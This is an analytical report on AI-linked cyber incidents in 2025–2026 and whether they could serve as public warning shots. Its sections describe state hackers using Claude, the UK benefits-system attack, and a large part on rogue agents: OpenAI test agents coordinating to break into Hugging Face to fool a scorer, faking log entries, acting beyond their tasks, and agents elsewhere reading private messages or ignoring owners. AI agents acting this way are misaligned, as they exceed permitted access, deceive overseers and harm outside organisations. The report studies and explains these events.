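The Bank of England's deputy governor thought in June that hackers with AI were a more immediate danger than AI traders, and the news since then has supported her view. In an AI cyberattack, a person or state deliberately breaks into computer systems, or tries to, and AI does enough of the work that the attackers would otherwise have needed clearly more people, skill or time. A criminal who has a chatbot correct the spelling in a ransom note doesn't qualify. Neither do the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because nobody had asked them to.

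Outsiders can rarely check whether an attack meets this definition. The victim holds the records of what happened on its systems, and if the attackers used a commercial model, the AI company holds the records of what they asked it to do. Neither usually publishes much, so the public has to decide whether to trust whoever announces the conclusion.

### A year of cases

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. From its own records, Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. It admitted that Claude's output had sometimes included supposed secrets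 that were public or didn't exist. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not released the technical traces that would let others check its account.

In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that an unknown hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, including taxpayer and voter records. The claim came from Gambit Security, an Israeli company that had found the hacker's conversations with Claude. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved, which is good evidence that someone had misused Claude. The size of the theft is less certain, because the national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access and the state of Jalisco denied a breach.

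AI's role in the theft of customers' data from South Korean banks is only alleged. The evidence from Switzerland is stronger. On 24 November the country's National Cyber Security Centre announced its first confirmed attacks with AI agents, and two days later its director, Florian Schütz, told the public broadcaster SRF that there had been five attacks and that the attackers got in four times. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, water and telecoms, and two of those succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported no major disruption.

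The agency had handled the victims' reports, so it was in a position to know. But it named no victims, and nobody knows who the attackers were. Constantin (2026), in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, noted that the first announcement had described every known attack as successful and that no one explained why the count had changed.

Other agencies described the same trend that week. Italy's incident response team said it had itself seen agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The Swiss and British agencies both said the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses.

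Over the year, increasingly senior people vouched for AI's part in the attacks, while the public saw less of the evidence. Anthropic published a report estimating how much of the work its model had done, and Gambit could cite conversations. The Swiss agency gave only a count, and the UK prime minister only stated that AI was involved.

### The attack on the UK's benefits system

On 26 November 2026 a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the UK's state pension and most working-age benefits. Officials took its online services down as a precaution. The department kept making its regular payments, about 2.5 million a day worth some £1.3 billion. It said it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost, although some of the affected systems held personal data.

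The main harm was therefore inconvenience and worry. The department put 600 extra staff on its helplines. On 2 December it restored the online platform for Universal Credit, a benefit that 8.4 million people receive. Other services, including those for pensions and disability benefits, were still down. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reported that people making new claims still had to prove their identity by phone or in person.

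On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" that the attackers had used AI. Later in the same answer he said, "we are confirming that it was an AI ...". Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, pointed out that Downing Street's wording that day was softer, saying only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. The work and pensions secretary said his department believed the attackers had used AI.

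None of them said whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the intrusion. The government did not name a suspect or the agency that had made the assessment. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warned readers not to mistake the assessment for a completed forensic finding, and the government had published no such finding by 4 December.

The attack's speed and nature don't prove that it used AI, because criminals automated their attacks long before they had language models, and an ordinary attack can also be fast. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 90% of AI-enabled attacks would look as fast as this one, and that 30% of other attacks would. If half of all serious attacks already used AI, the chance that this one did would be 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If only a fifth did, the chance would be about 43%. The inference therefore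 depends heavily on how common AI-enabled attacks already are. The NCSC's report of a marked rise makes the prime minister's claim more plausible, but it doesn't give the share of attacks that use AI.

Officials may also have evidence they can't publish during the investigation, so the claim may well be right. But so far the attack meets only half of the definition. The department has confirmed that it was deliberate, but nobody has shown publicly that AI did a material part of the work.

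The claim was also useful to Burnham because it made his broader argument about AI more urgent, whatever part AI actually played in the attack. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reported that in the same session he read out a letter from the AI Security Institute about companies using AI to build their next models, and said that the technology was at a "tipping point".

### Outages without an attacker

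Two weeks earlier, people had suspected AI in two failures, but officials and engineers gave explanations that didn't involve it. On 12 November an outage took down Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services worldwide for more than 24 hours. On 13 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for just over four hours because its controllers were getting unreliable radar and radio signals. About 12,462 flights were cancelled that day.

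Users on X immediately blamed the FAA ground stop on bad AI, foreign hackers or the Microsoft outage, according to Blaze Media's *You’ll never guess what caused the biggest FAA ground stop since 9/11* (2026). They had some reason to suspect AI, since the FAA had put SMART, a new AI system for planning air traffic, into its control centres only days before. A reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether he was certain that neither a cyberattack nor rogue AI was responsible, and he replied that nothing was completely certain. In The Tribune's *No evidence of cyberattack or rogue AI in FAA outage*, he explained that nobody had claimed responsibility and that investigators had found no trace of an intruder.

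The FAA ruled out SMART as the cause the same evening (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). The next day its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Microsoft blamed a software defect it had introduced in July without noticing, and said neither hackers nor AI agents were involved.

Officials in both countries spoke before the investigations were complete, but the Americans gave outsiders more to check. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), the FAA traced the trouble to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed old equipment. It named two sites, one in Texas and one in Arkansas, where a contractor had been installing a router. The network stabilized when the FAA blocked both sites. That is much better evidence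 than the speed of an attack, although Bedford said investigators had not yet found the exact fault.

The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed old equipment for the outage. He had been asking Congress for years to fund its replacement, and he called the outage a sign that lawmakers should do so. This doesn't make Duffy or Burnham wrong, but each blamed a cause that strengthened the case for a policy he already wanted.

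An official denial may not persuade everyone. In *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up*, published in Newsweek, Rahmanan (2026) admitted to almost hoping that the government was hiding something, because a skilled attacker would be a less alarming explanation than routine maintenance. Some people will keep believing that AI grounded the flights, just as some will doubt that it had anything to do with the DWP attack. MIRI's attribution criterion depends only on what people believe, so a false belief could in principle produce a warning shot. But if investigators later disproved it, people would have a reason to dismiss the next claim, even if that one were true.

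### Disruption draws more attention than skill

The best-known cyberattack on American infrastructure needed little skill. On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, whose pipes carry about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, discovered that criminals had locked some of its office computers and were demanding a ransom. The company shut the pipeline down itself, in case the attack spread, and paid the ransom, about $4.4 million. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks and thousands of petrol stations ran dry before the pipeline restarted on 12 May. Later that month the government imposed its first mandatory cybersecurity rules on pipeline companies.

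The attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid were far more skilful. On 23 December 2015 hackers, whom the US later identified as Russian military intelligence officers, cut off power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. This was the first confirmed blackout caused by hackers. A year later they cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, using software written to operate grid equipment. Specialists still study both attacks, but few other people outside Ukraine are likely to remember them.

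The comparison is imperfect because the fuel shortage lasted for days and happened in the United States, which gets far more of the world's press coverage than Ukraine did in 2015. The Ukrainian attacks also disrupted daily life. The contrast therefore supports only the modest claim that technical skill adds little to public attention when the disruption is short and far away.

The recent cases fit this pattern. Schütz gave his figures on the same Thursday that the attack hit the DWP. There was stronger evidence that AI agents were behind the Swiss attacks, which had reached infrastructure operators, but nobody lost power or water. In Britain nobody had shown publicly what AI had done, but millions of people couldn't use a service they relied on, and within four days the prime minister was answering questions about it. The American grounding, which stranded an estimated 1.5 million passengers,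 did not involve an attacker.

In both the Colonial and Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) cases, the victims switched off the service themselves. The DWP's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* explained that bringing services back too quickly could create a much bigger risk. How noticeable an attack is therefore depends partly on how cautious the victim is. An attempted break-in becomes national news when a cautious department shuts down its services, but a reckless one might keep its website running and suffer a worse loss that nobody hears about for months.

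A cyberattack may not teach the public much about AI. People may notice an attack that reveals very little about what AI can do, and miss one that would alarm specialists but disrupts nothing.

### The warning about encryption

A US government warning in December 2026 is a good example of technical news without disruption. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. They said American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

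The agencies did not claim that AI had broken the internet's encryption or that anyone had used the discoveries in an attack, and they did not name the affected systems. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The discoveries aren't an AI cyberattack by the definition used here, because nobody has broken into anything with them.

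Much of the confusion came from separate research that Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind much of the newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods. In the same week, the government urged everyone to adopt the new encryption faster. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, found it unclear whether the government's warning referred to Anthropic's work. The NSA had spoken of several companies, and its advice left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

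The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the encryption standards for civilian use. In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in the newer standards. It urged organisations to move to them quickly and said it was time to reconsider how long the older ones would last. Soghoian (2026) noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement did not seem to address the discoveries companies had disclosed privately.

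People guessed at the missing details. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that the two main kinds of web encryption were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one widely used method was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a method broken if an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is still far too slow to use. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. Only people who know what the companies found can say who is right, and Soghoian understands that they are sworn to secrecy.

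Even a real break in encryption might never produce a visible event. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a government read ten years of another country's messages this way, the victims might never find out, let alone learn that AI had made it possible. On Slovic's scale, the break would rate very high for unknown risk, but people would have nothing to dread until someone revealed it.

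### Whether a steady series dulls the alarm

Some people expect a long run of AI cyberattacks to make a warning shot less likely. Each attack would resemble the last, so people would stop being surprised, much as Gwern expected with harmless chatbot failures. Each attack would also give governments and companies a reason to buy more AI, because defenders would need it to keep up with faster attackers. The companies whose technology made the attacks easier would then gain customers from them, and the backlash would never build up.

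The first reason gets mixed support from the news up to early December 2026. There was a lot of hacking to get used to. Between 20 and 30 November, The Record, Martin's outlet, also reported hacks or breaches involving FIFA, McDonald's in Japan, the Japanese power company JERA and the West Virginia legislature. Hacked supermarket software had left fridges at British meat suppliers warming up. On the day Burnham spoke, Canada made a similar claim about AI in a breach of its export-permit system, according to the security news digest ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026).

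Yet the DWP attack came almost three months into the rise that the NCSC had reported, and it still became a national issue. A series of similar attacks probably dulls public attention, but a series of worsening attacks may sharpen it, because it looks like a trend. Kingdon's second air crash had this effect. The attacks had escalated from unnamed Swiss firms to a service with millions of users. If the next ten attacks are all about as bad as the DWP one, and the payments keep arriving, the public may well lose interest.

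There is more support for the second reason. When Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign in 2025, it argued that the abilities the attackers had misused also made Claude crucial for defence. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026), Louis Mosley of Palantir, a data company with more than £600 million in British public contracts, said after the DWP attack that defence still worked at "analogue speed". The American agencies responded to the encryption discoveries with a plan to work with the AI companies to strengthen infrastructure before criminals get the same abilities. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, endorsed the move to newer encryption that day, and neither they nor the agencies proposed slowing AI down.

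The case for using AI in defence is partly self-serving, but a security team that meets once a week will not keep up if agents can break into many systems within hours. The agencies closest to the attacks, however, recommend more ordinary measures. The NCSC told organisations to do the basics, and the Swiss agency wants them to repair critical flaws within 24 hours. It is doubtful that people can do that without AI. The British government had conceded in January that it could not meet its target of fixing known weaknesses across all public bodies by 2030.

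Burnham's response fits the argument less well. He ordered a review of the government's cyber defences, but he also used the attack to call for human control over AI, which goes beyond better software for the DWP. His response suggests that the remedy depends a good deal on who speaks first and what they already want.

For a plausible first case that resembles the DWP attack, the ratings are:

- Visibility: high. An attack that stops a service used by millions leads the national news and gets coverage abroad. A break-in with no major disruption, like the Swiss or Mexican cases, would rate medium at best.
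- Attribution: medium. Officials would probably mention AI within days, but people would blame the hackers, a foreign state or the victim's poor security at least as much. Proof of what AI did might take months or stay secret.
- Emotional resonance: medium. People who depend on the service would be frightened, while others would find it worrying but remote as long as the money kept arriving. Deaths in a hospital or a long power cut in winter would raise this to high.

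## AI agents that act without permission, and accidents at AI developers

In the cases in this section, nobody meant to break in, unlike the hackers behind the Swiss and British attacks. Either an agent went rogue, meaning it acted without permission, or there was a *developer accident*, meaning the effects of a test or training run reached the outside world.

Most of the cases that became public in 2026 involved both an agent acting without permission and an accident at an AI developer. AI companies set their most capable models very hard tasks, including hacking, and sometimes remove the safeguards that customers get, which gives agents more chance to overstep than almost anywhere else. Either type of event can also happen alone. If a company mistakenly points a hacking exercise at a real firm's server and the agent attacks it as instructed, that is a developer accident, but the agent has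 not acted without permission. If an assistant on someone's phone reads private messages without permission, it is a rogue agent, but no test has gone wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August and give detailed accounts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, wrote the second account with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

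OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent software with a flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data called the *flag*. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI left out the filters that normally stop them from doing dangerous hacking work. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. The agents that did most of the damage ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

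Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

On the evening of 8 July a stuck agent left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within hours more than 50 had joined in, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, with one agent sending hundreds of assignments to others. On 10 July they turned to Hugging Face, and the next day they got into its servers. By that afternoon about 700 agents, the vast majority of those then using the message board, were taking part. A large share of the runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access a day later.

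The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and some of the company's credentials. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking benchmarks.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) first admitted its part on 21 July, saying the models were trying to steal the test solutions and were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation a week later.

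METR explains the attack differently, based on the agents' *chains of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Words such as "believed" here describe that text. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer that would help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

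OpenAI's August account still lists looking up solutions as a primary driver, but it also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer. The difference matters because a way to fool the scorer would help with every test, while a stolen answer key helps with only one.

METR also found that agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents. At least 20% of the agents in its sample showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries, all apparently small trials. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people, but people would have read the same records. Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

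These findings rest on about 1,300 records, which METR had to read largely with the help of AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details, although METR says the investigators disclosed any important removals. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the work. The findings are still much better evidence than the public has for any other case of this type.

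### Who knew, and when

On 12 May, two months before the attack, an agent in a training run left a message for other agents. Later that month, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. The people who handled the outage did not know what the earlier team had seen, so they repaired the service and let the hacking tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these incidents as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

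Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, caught the intrusion. The company disclosed it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), saying it did not know which model had powered the attacker. OpenAI's alarms went off three days later, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the break-in, nine days after they had got into the servers. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public the next day.

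For those five days the event looked like misuse. Hugging Face had reported it to the police and wondered whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its limits removed or a freely downloadable one. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. It was clear to everyone that AI had carried out the attack, but only OpenAI could show that nobody had asked for it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, people would probably remember July's attack as the work of an unknown criminal.

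### Victims who didn't notice

Hugging Face was unusual in catching the agents itself. Also in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the live systems of outside organisations. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) reports that the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. None of the three organisations had noticed, according to *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. In September, OpenAI apologised to Australia because its agents had got into four government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agents had written files to the portal, but OpenAI found no evidence that they had accessed anyone's medical records.

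The Indian cases are the clearest example. On 15 October the country's computer emergency team, CERT-In, said several AI companies had told it that their agents had accessed the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The agents had read business records that included personal data. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that none of the organisations had detected this. They learned of it because the AI companies found it in their own reviews and chose to disclose it. CERT-In did not name the companies or the organisations, so people whose personal data was in the records have no way to find out. Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* notes that CERT-In also did not say how many victims or records there were.

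The other victim known to have noticed also works in AI. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a well-known mathematics benchmark. Trajectory Labs, a research firm, had given the agents the impossible task of obtaining official answers to problems that did not exist, and had repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents tried to hack and to pose as Epoch's staff, though they had not been told to do either. Epoch set up a channel through which agents could write to its employees, and logged 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a test address in three hours. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Google built the model but did not run the test. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary, the press reported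 the case on 16 November, almost four weeks after the probing began.

Some cases in November happened outside tests. Meta's assistant Muse reminded an employee to answer a private message on the encrypted app Signal, though the employee had never given it access to other apps. Reuters found more than two dozen internal posts about unprompted behaviour by Muse, and Meta called its reading of Signal messages "isolated incidents". In the same week, a security company, NewCore, said that two agents from xAI had made 31 attempts in five days to get into its employees' work accounts, after the owner of one agent had told it four times not to act on its own. All 31 attempts failed. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* recounts both cases. Users or reporters were the first to report these cases, probably because the agents were working in front of them.

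When an agent misbehaves inside a company, the public usually learns of it only if the company discloses it. Disclosure can create legal risk. For example, California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses the company's admissions to investigators against it. METR acknowledged considering a similar problem, since a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in.

### An estimate of the hidden cases

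The California suit, filed on 16 November, gives one of the few figures on how many incidents are not made public. It alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators about more than 80. If that is right, there were about two undisclosed incidents for each public one ((80 − 27) ÷ 27). Inc. Russia reports that, on the state's account, OpenAI notified dozens of affected organisations, so they knew of some cases that the public did not.

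A company's count also leaves out any incidents its own reviews miss, and nobody outside the company knows how good those reviews are. If they caught only half of the incidents, there would have been about 160 in total, and about five hidden incidents for each public one.

A reasonable but very uncertain estimate is therefore two to five hidden cases for each public one. No court has tested California's figures, which cover a single company and don't mean there were 80 successful break-ins. The 50% detection rate is invented. Hidden cases are probably milder on average, since serious ones are harder to keep quiet. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be trivial, but if even 1% of 20,000 had reached outside systems, that would be 200 cases, and the estimate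 would be much too low.

The silence of victims is hardly any evidence either way, because most of the known victims were silent too.

### Goals nobody set, or badly isolated tests

People who accept all the facts above still disagree about what the agents' behaviour means. Some think it shows AI systems pursuing goals nobody gave them, while others think these were accidents caused by OpenAI and other developers running dangerous tests carelessly.

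There is a good deal of evidence for the second. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks without teaching them when to stop, and it did not run its usual monitoring on them. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. When it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's models seem to have mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and Trajectory Labs came close to ordering its agents to go too far. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

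But poor isolation explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they tried. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway. One decided that it should not harm real infrastructure, paused, and went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO". Wanting a high score doesn't explain why agents gave up their own chances to help others. OpenAI's review also found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe systems beyond the task had become more common during a training run, so the tendency existed before ExploitGym. The review found that training had rewarded some of the probing.

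One test from the beginning of this report is whether the behaviour returns after a repair. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in training again escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. This was far milder than the July incident, and the single account of it is disputed, but it suggests that the repair had addressed the symptom rather than the cause.

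Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, gives the most alarmed interpretation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compared the July attack with the cheating she knew of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. By that comparison, she wrote, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which they could use to gradually gain control of its later models.

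The comparison with half a year earlier is fair, since 1,200 agents cooperating for days is a very large change. The percentage is much harder to defend because it assumes that the next jump will be as big as the last and in the same direction. METR's investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done anything more harmful, and Cotra herself says the agents were not trying very hard to hide. Her forecast about hidden operations at least has a date, early 2027, so people can check it, although a successful hidden operation would be difficult to see.

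A reader replying to her suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because sending messages and hiding information may be useful to a system that is trying very hard to complete a task. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, also warns against crediting the agents with loyalty or a fear of death. She finds the technical explanation in some ways more troubling than one based on human motives, because if chasing a score is enough to produce deception, a system can deceive without first developing malice.

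That seems right, and it makes the two readings closer than they sound. Both describe systems that will do things their makers never intended when a goal is badly specified and nobody is watching. They differ over whether the remedy is a better sandbox or a change in how companies train models. OpenAI has accepted both, concluding that the failure was one of alignment as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. It also called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, whereas Microsoft had treated Sydney as a fault of long conversations. OpenAI had a reason to say "the world", since it spreads the responsibility, but companies at fault rarely choose the more frightening description.

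### A frightening story that hurt few people

AI's role is unusually easy to establish in these cases. After the attack on Britain's benefits system, the government had only its judgement that the hackers had used AI. After July's attack, OpenAI had the agents' own messages and a motive to tell the story before others did. Blaming the company still draws attention to AI, because the company built the AI. The security writer Bruce Schneier compared the situation to a dog bite, for which the owner is responsible.

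The messages also make a vivid story. Agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and one wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered others. Two readers commenting on Hugging Face's announcement compared the event to the *Terminator* films. Such an event scores very high on unknown risk on Slovic's scale, and it signals a good deal about what may come next.

Almost nobody felt any effects, though. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI's customers lost neither data nor service. In India, the agents apparently only read the records, whereas a criminal would have sold them or emptied an account. People notice a stolen identity when a bill arrives, but they get no such sign when an agent opens a file during a test. The Muse case was much smaller, but it may bother ordinary people more, because a machine that reads your private messages is easier to imagine than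 one that attacks a server.

The ratings assume a plausible first case that resembles the attack on Hugging Face, in which a company admits within weeks that its agents broke into another organisation:

- Visibility: medium. It makes the general news, but mostly specialists follow the details, and the public hears of it late. If the company says nothing and the victim has noticed nothing, visibility is low or zero.
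- Attribution: high. The company's own records show what the agents did, and no rival culprit exists. People would argue about what the behaviour means, not about whether AI was responsible.
- Emotional resonance: medium. The story is frightening, but the harm is remote and has no face. An agent that stopped a hospital's equipment, like the one in the AI Futures Project's scenario, would raise this to high.

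## Biological near-misses, and why they would stay hidden

A failed attempt to make a biological weapon with AI's help might leave only a banned account as evidence, and most of the few people who knew about it would have reasons to keep quiet. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages, and both Hugging Face and OpenAI described the attack publicly.

This section covers three kinds of event. In a *foiled attempt*, a person or state tries to use AI to make or spread a biological weapon, but fails or is caught before the weapon reaches anyone. In a *laboratory accident*, a dangerous organism or toxin escapes, or nearly escapes, from work that AI materially helped with, without anyone intending harm. In an *AI-assisted outbreak*, people fall ill with a disease that would not have spread without AI's contribution, whether someone released it on purpose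 or by mistake. An outbreak is no longer a near-miss, but it is included because it is the harm that near-misses would warn of.

The closest public match to a foiled attempt is an alleged plot that police in India investigated in 2025. A doctor and others allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to learn how to make a deadly toxin, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

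The evidence on ChatGPT users is harder to classify. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked the chatbot about biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). One user got detailed instructions for a toxin and mentioned killing their parents, according to a Romanian summary, Mediafax's *WSJ*. People who knew of similar requests to other companies' chatbots could not tell whether the requests were real attempts or tests of what the chatbots would answer.

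Nobody appears to have publicly tied a laboratory accident to AI-assisted work. There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project by itself or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

### Who would know, and why they might say nothing

The AI company would often know first, because it holds the conversations. OpenAI banned the accounts described in the Journal's report but did not tell the police. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, OpenAI goes to law enforcement when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm, and US law generally leaves that decision to the company. Someone who asks alarming questions and then loses their account may never seem to pose an imminent risk.

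Companies have a decent reason for restraint in reporting users. Most people who ask about poisons are students, novelists or merely curious, and reporting all of them would betray their privacy and swamp the police. Companies also have less admirable reasons, since reporting a plot reveals that their model answered the plotter, which invites lawsuits and bad headlines.

Companies have also kept quiet about embarrassing matters outside biology. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI waited weeks to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki. Futurism, citing the Journal, described a worse case, in which OpenAI staff urged the company's leaders to warn the police about an 18-year-old's conversations about gun violence. The leaders decided not to, and months later she killed seven other people and herself in British Columbia. If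 she had never attacked anyone, the public would probably not know about the conversations.

Police have different reasons for keeping a near-miss quiet. During an investigation they don't want to alert accomplices, and in Britain contempt of court law limits what anyone can publish once a case is under way. A trial would normally bring out the facts, perhaps a year or two later. But prosecutors would have to prove what the defendant meant to do, and AI's part might be mentioned only briefly.

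Intelligence services would be the least likely to disclose a near-miss. Secrecy laws bind their staff, and announcing a foiled plot can reveal how they learned of it. On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said he gave AI-enabled biological weapons the greatest weight among misuses but described them as "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. Blaise Metreweli, who runs the foreign intelligence service MI6, said at the Doha Forum that her service was monitoring the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, but Mediafax's report of the speech mentions no cases. McCallum's remark is good evidence that no such attack has succeeded in Britain, but weaker evidence about attempts that failed early.

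Anyone who knows the details may also worry about giving others ideas. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot for an AI company and was frightened when it suggested steps he hadn't asked about. According to LiFO's *Τα AI chatbots μπορούν να περιγράψουν πώς φτιάχνονται βιολογικά όπλα*, a Greek account of New York Times reporting, he asked that the pathogen not be named. The risk of giving others ideas is a good reason to leave out a recipe, but not to hide that an attempt took place.

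### The cases Anthropic published

The best argument for publishing is that each company sees only its own users. If a company describes how a dangerous user behaved, other companies can look for the same behaviour, and governments get evidence about a threat they otherwise know mainly from tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave these reasons in September when it described five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no private company had published evidence like this before.

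In the case Anthropic described most fully, its filters blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The proposed research involved altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and that later sent refused questions to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and told governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days, and the research continued.

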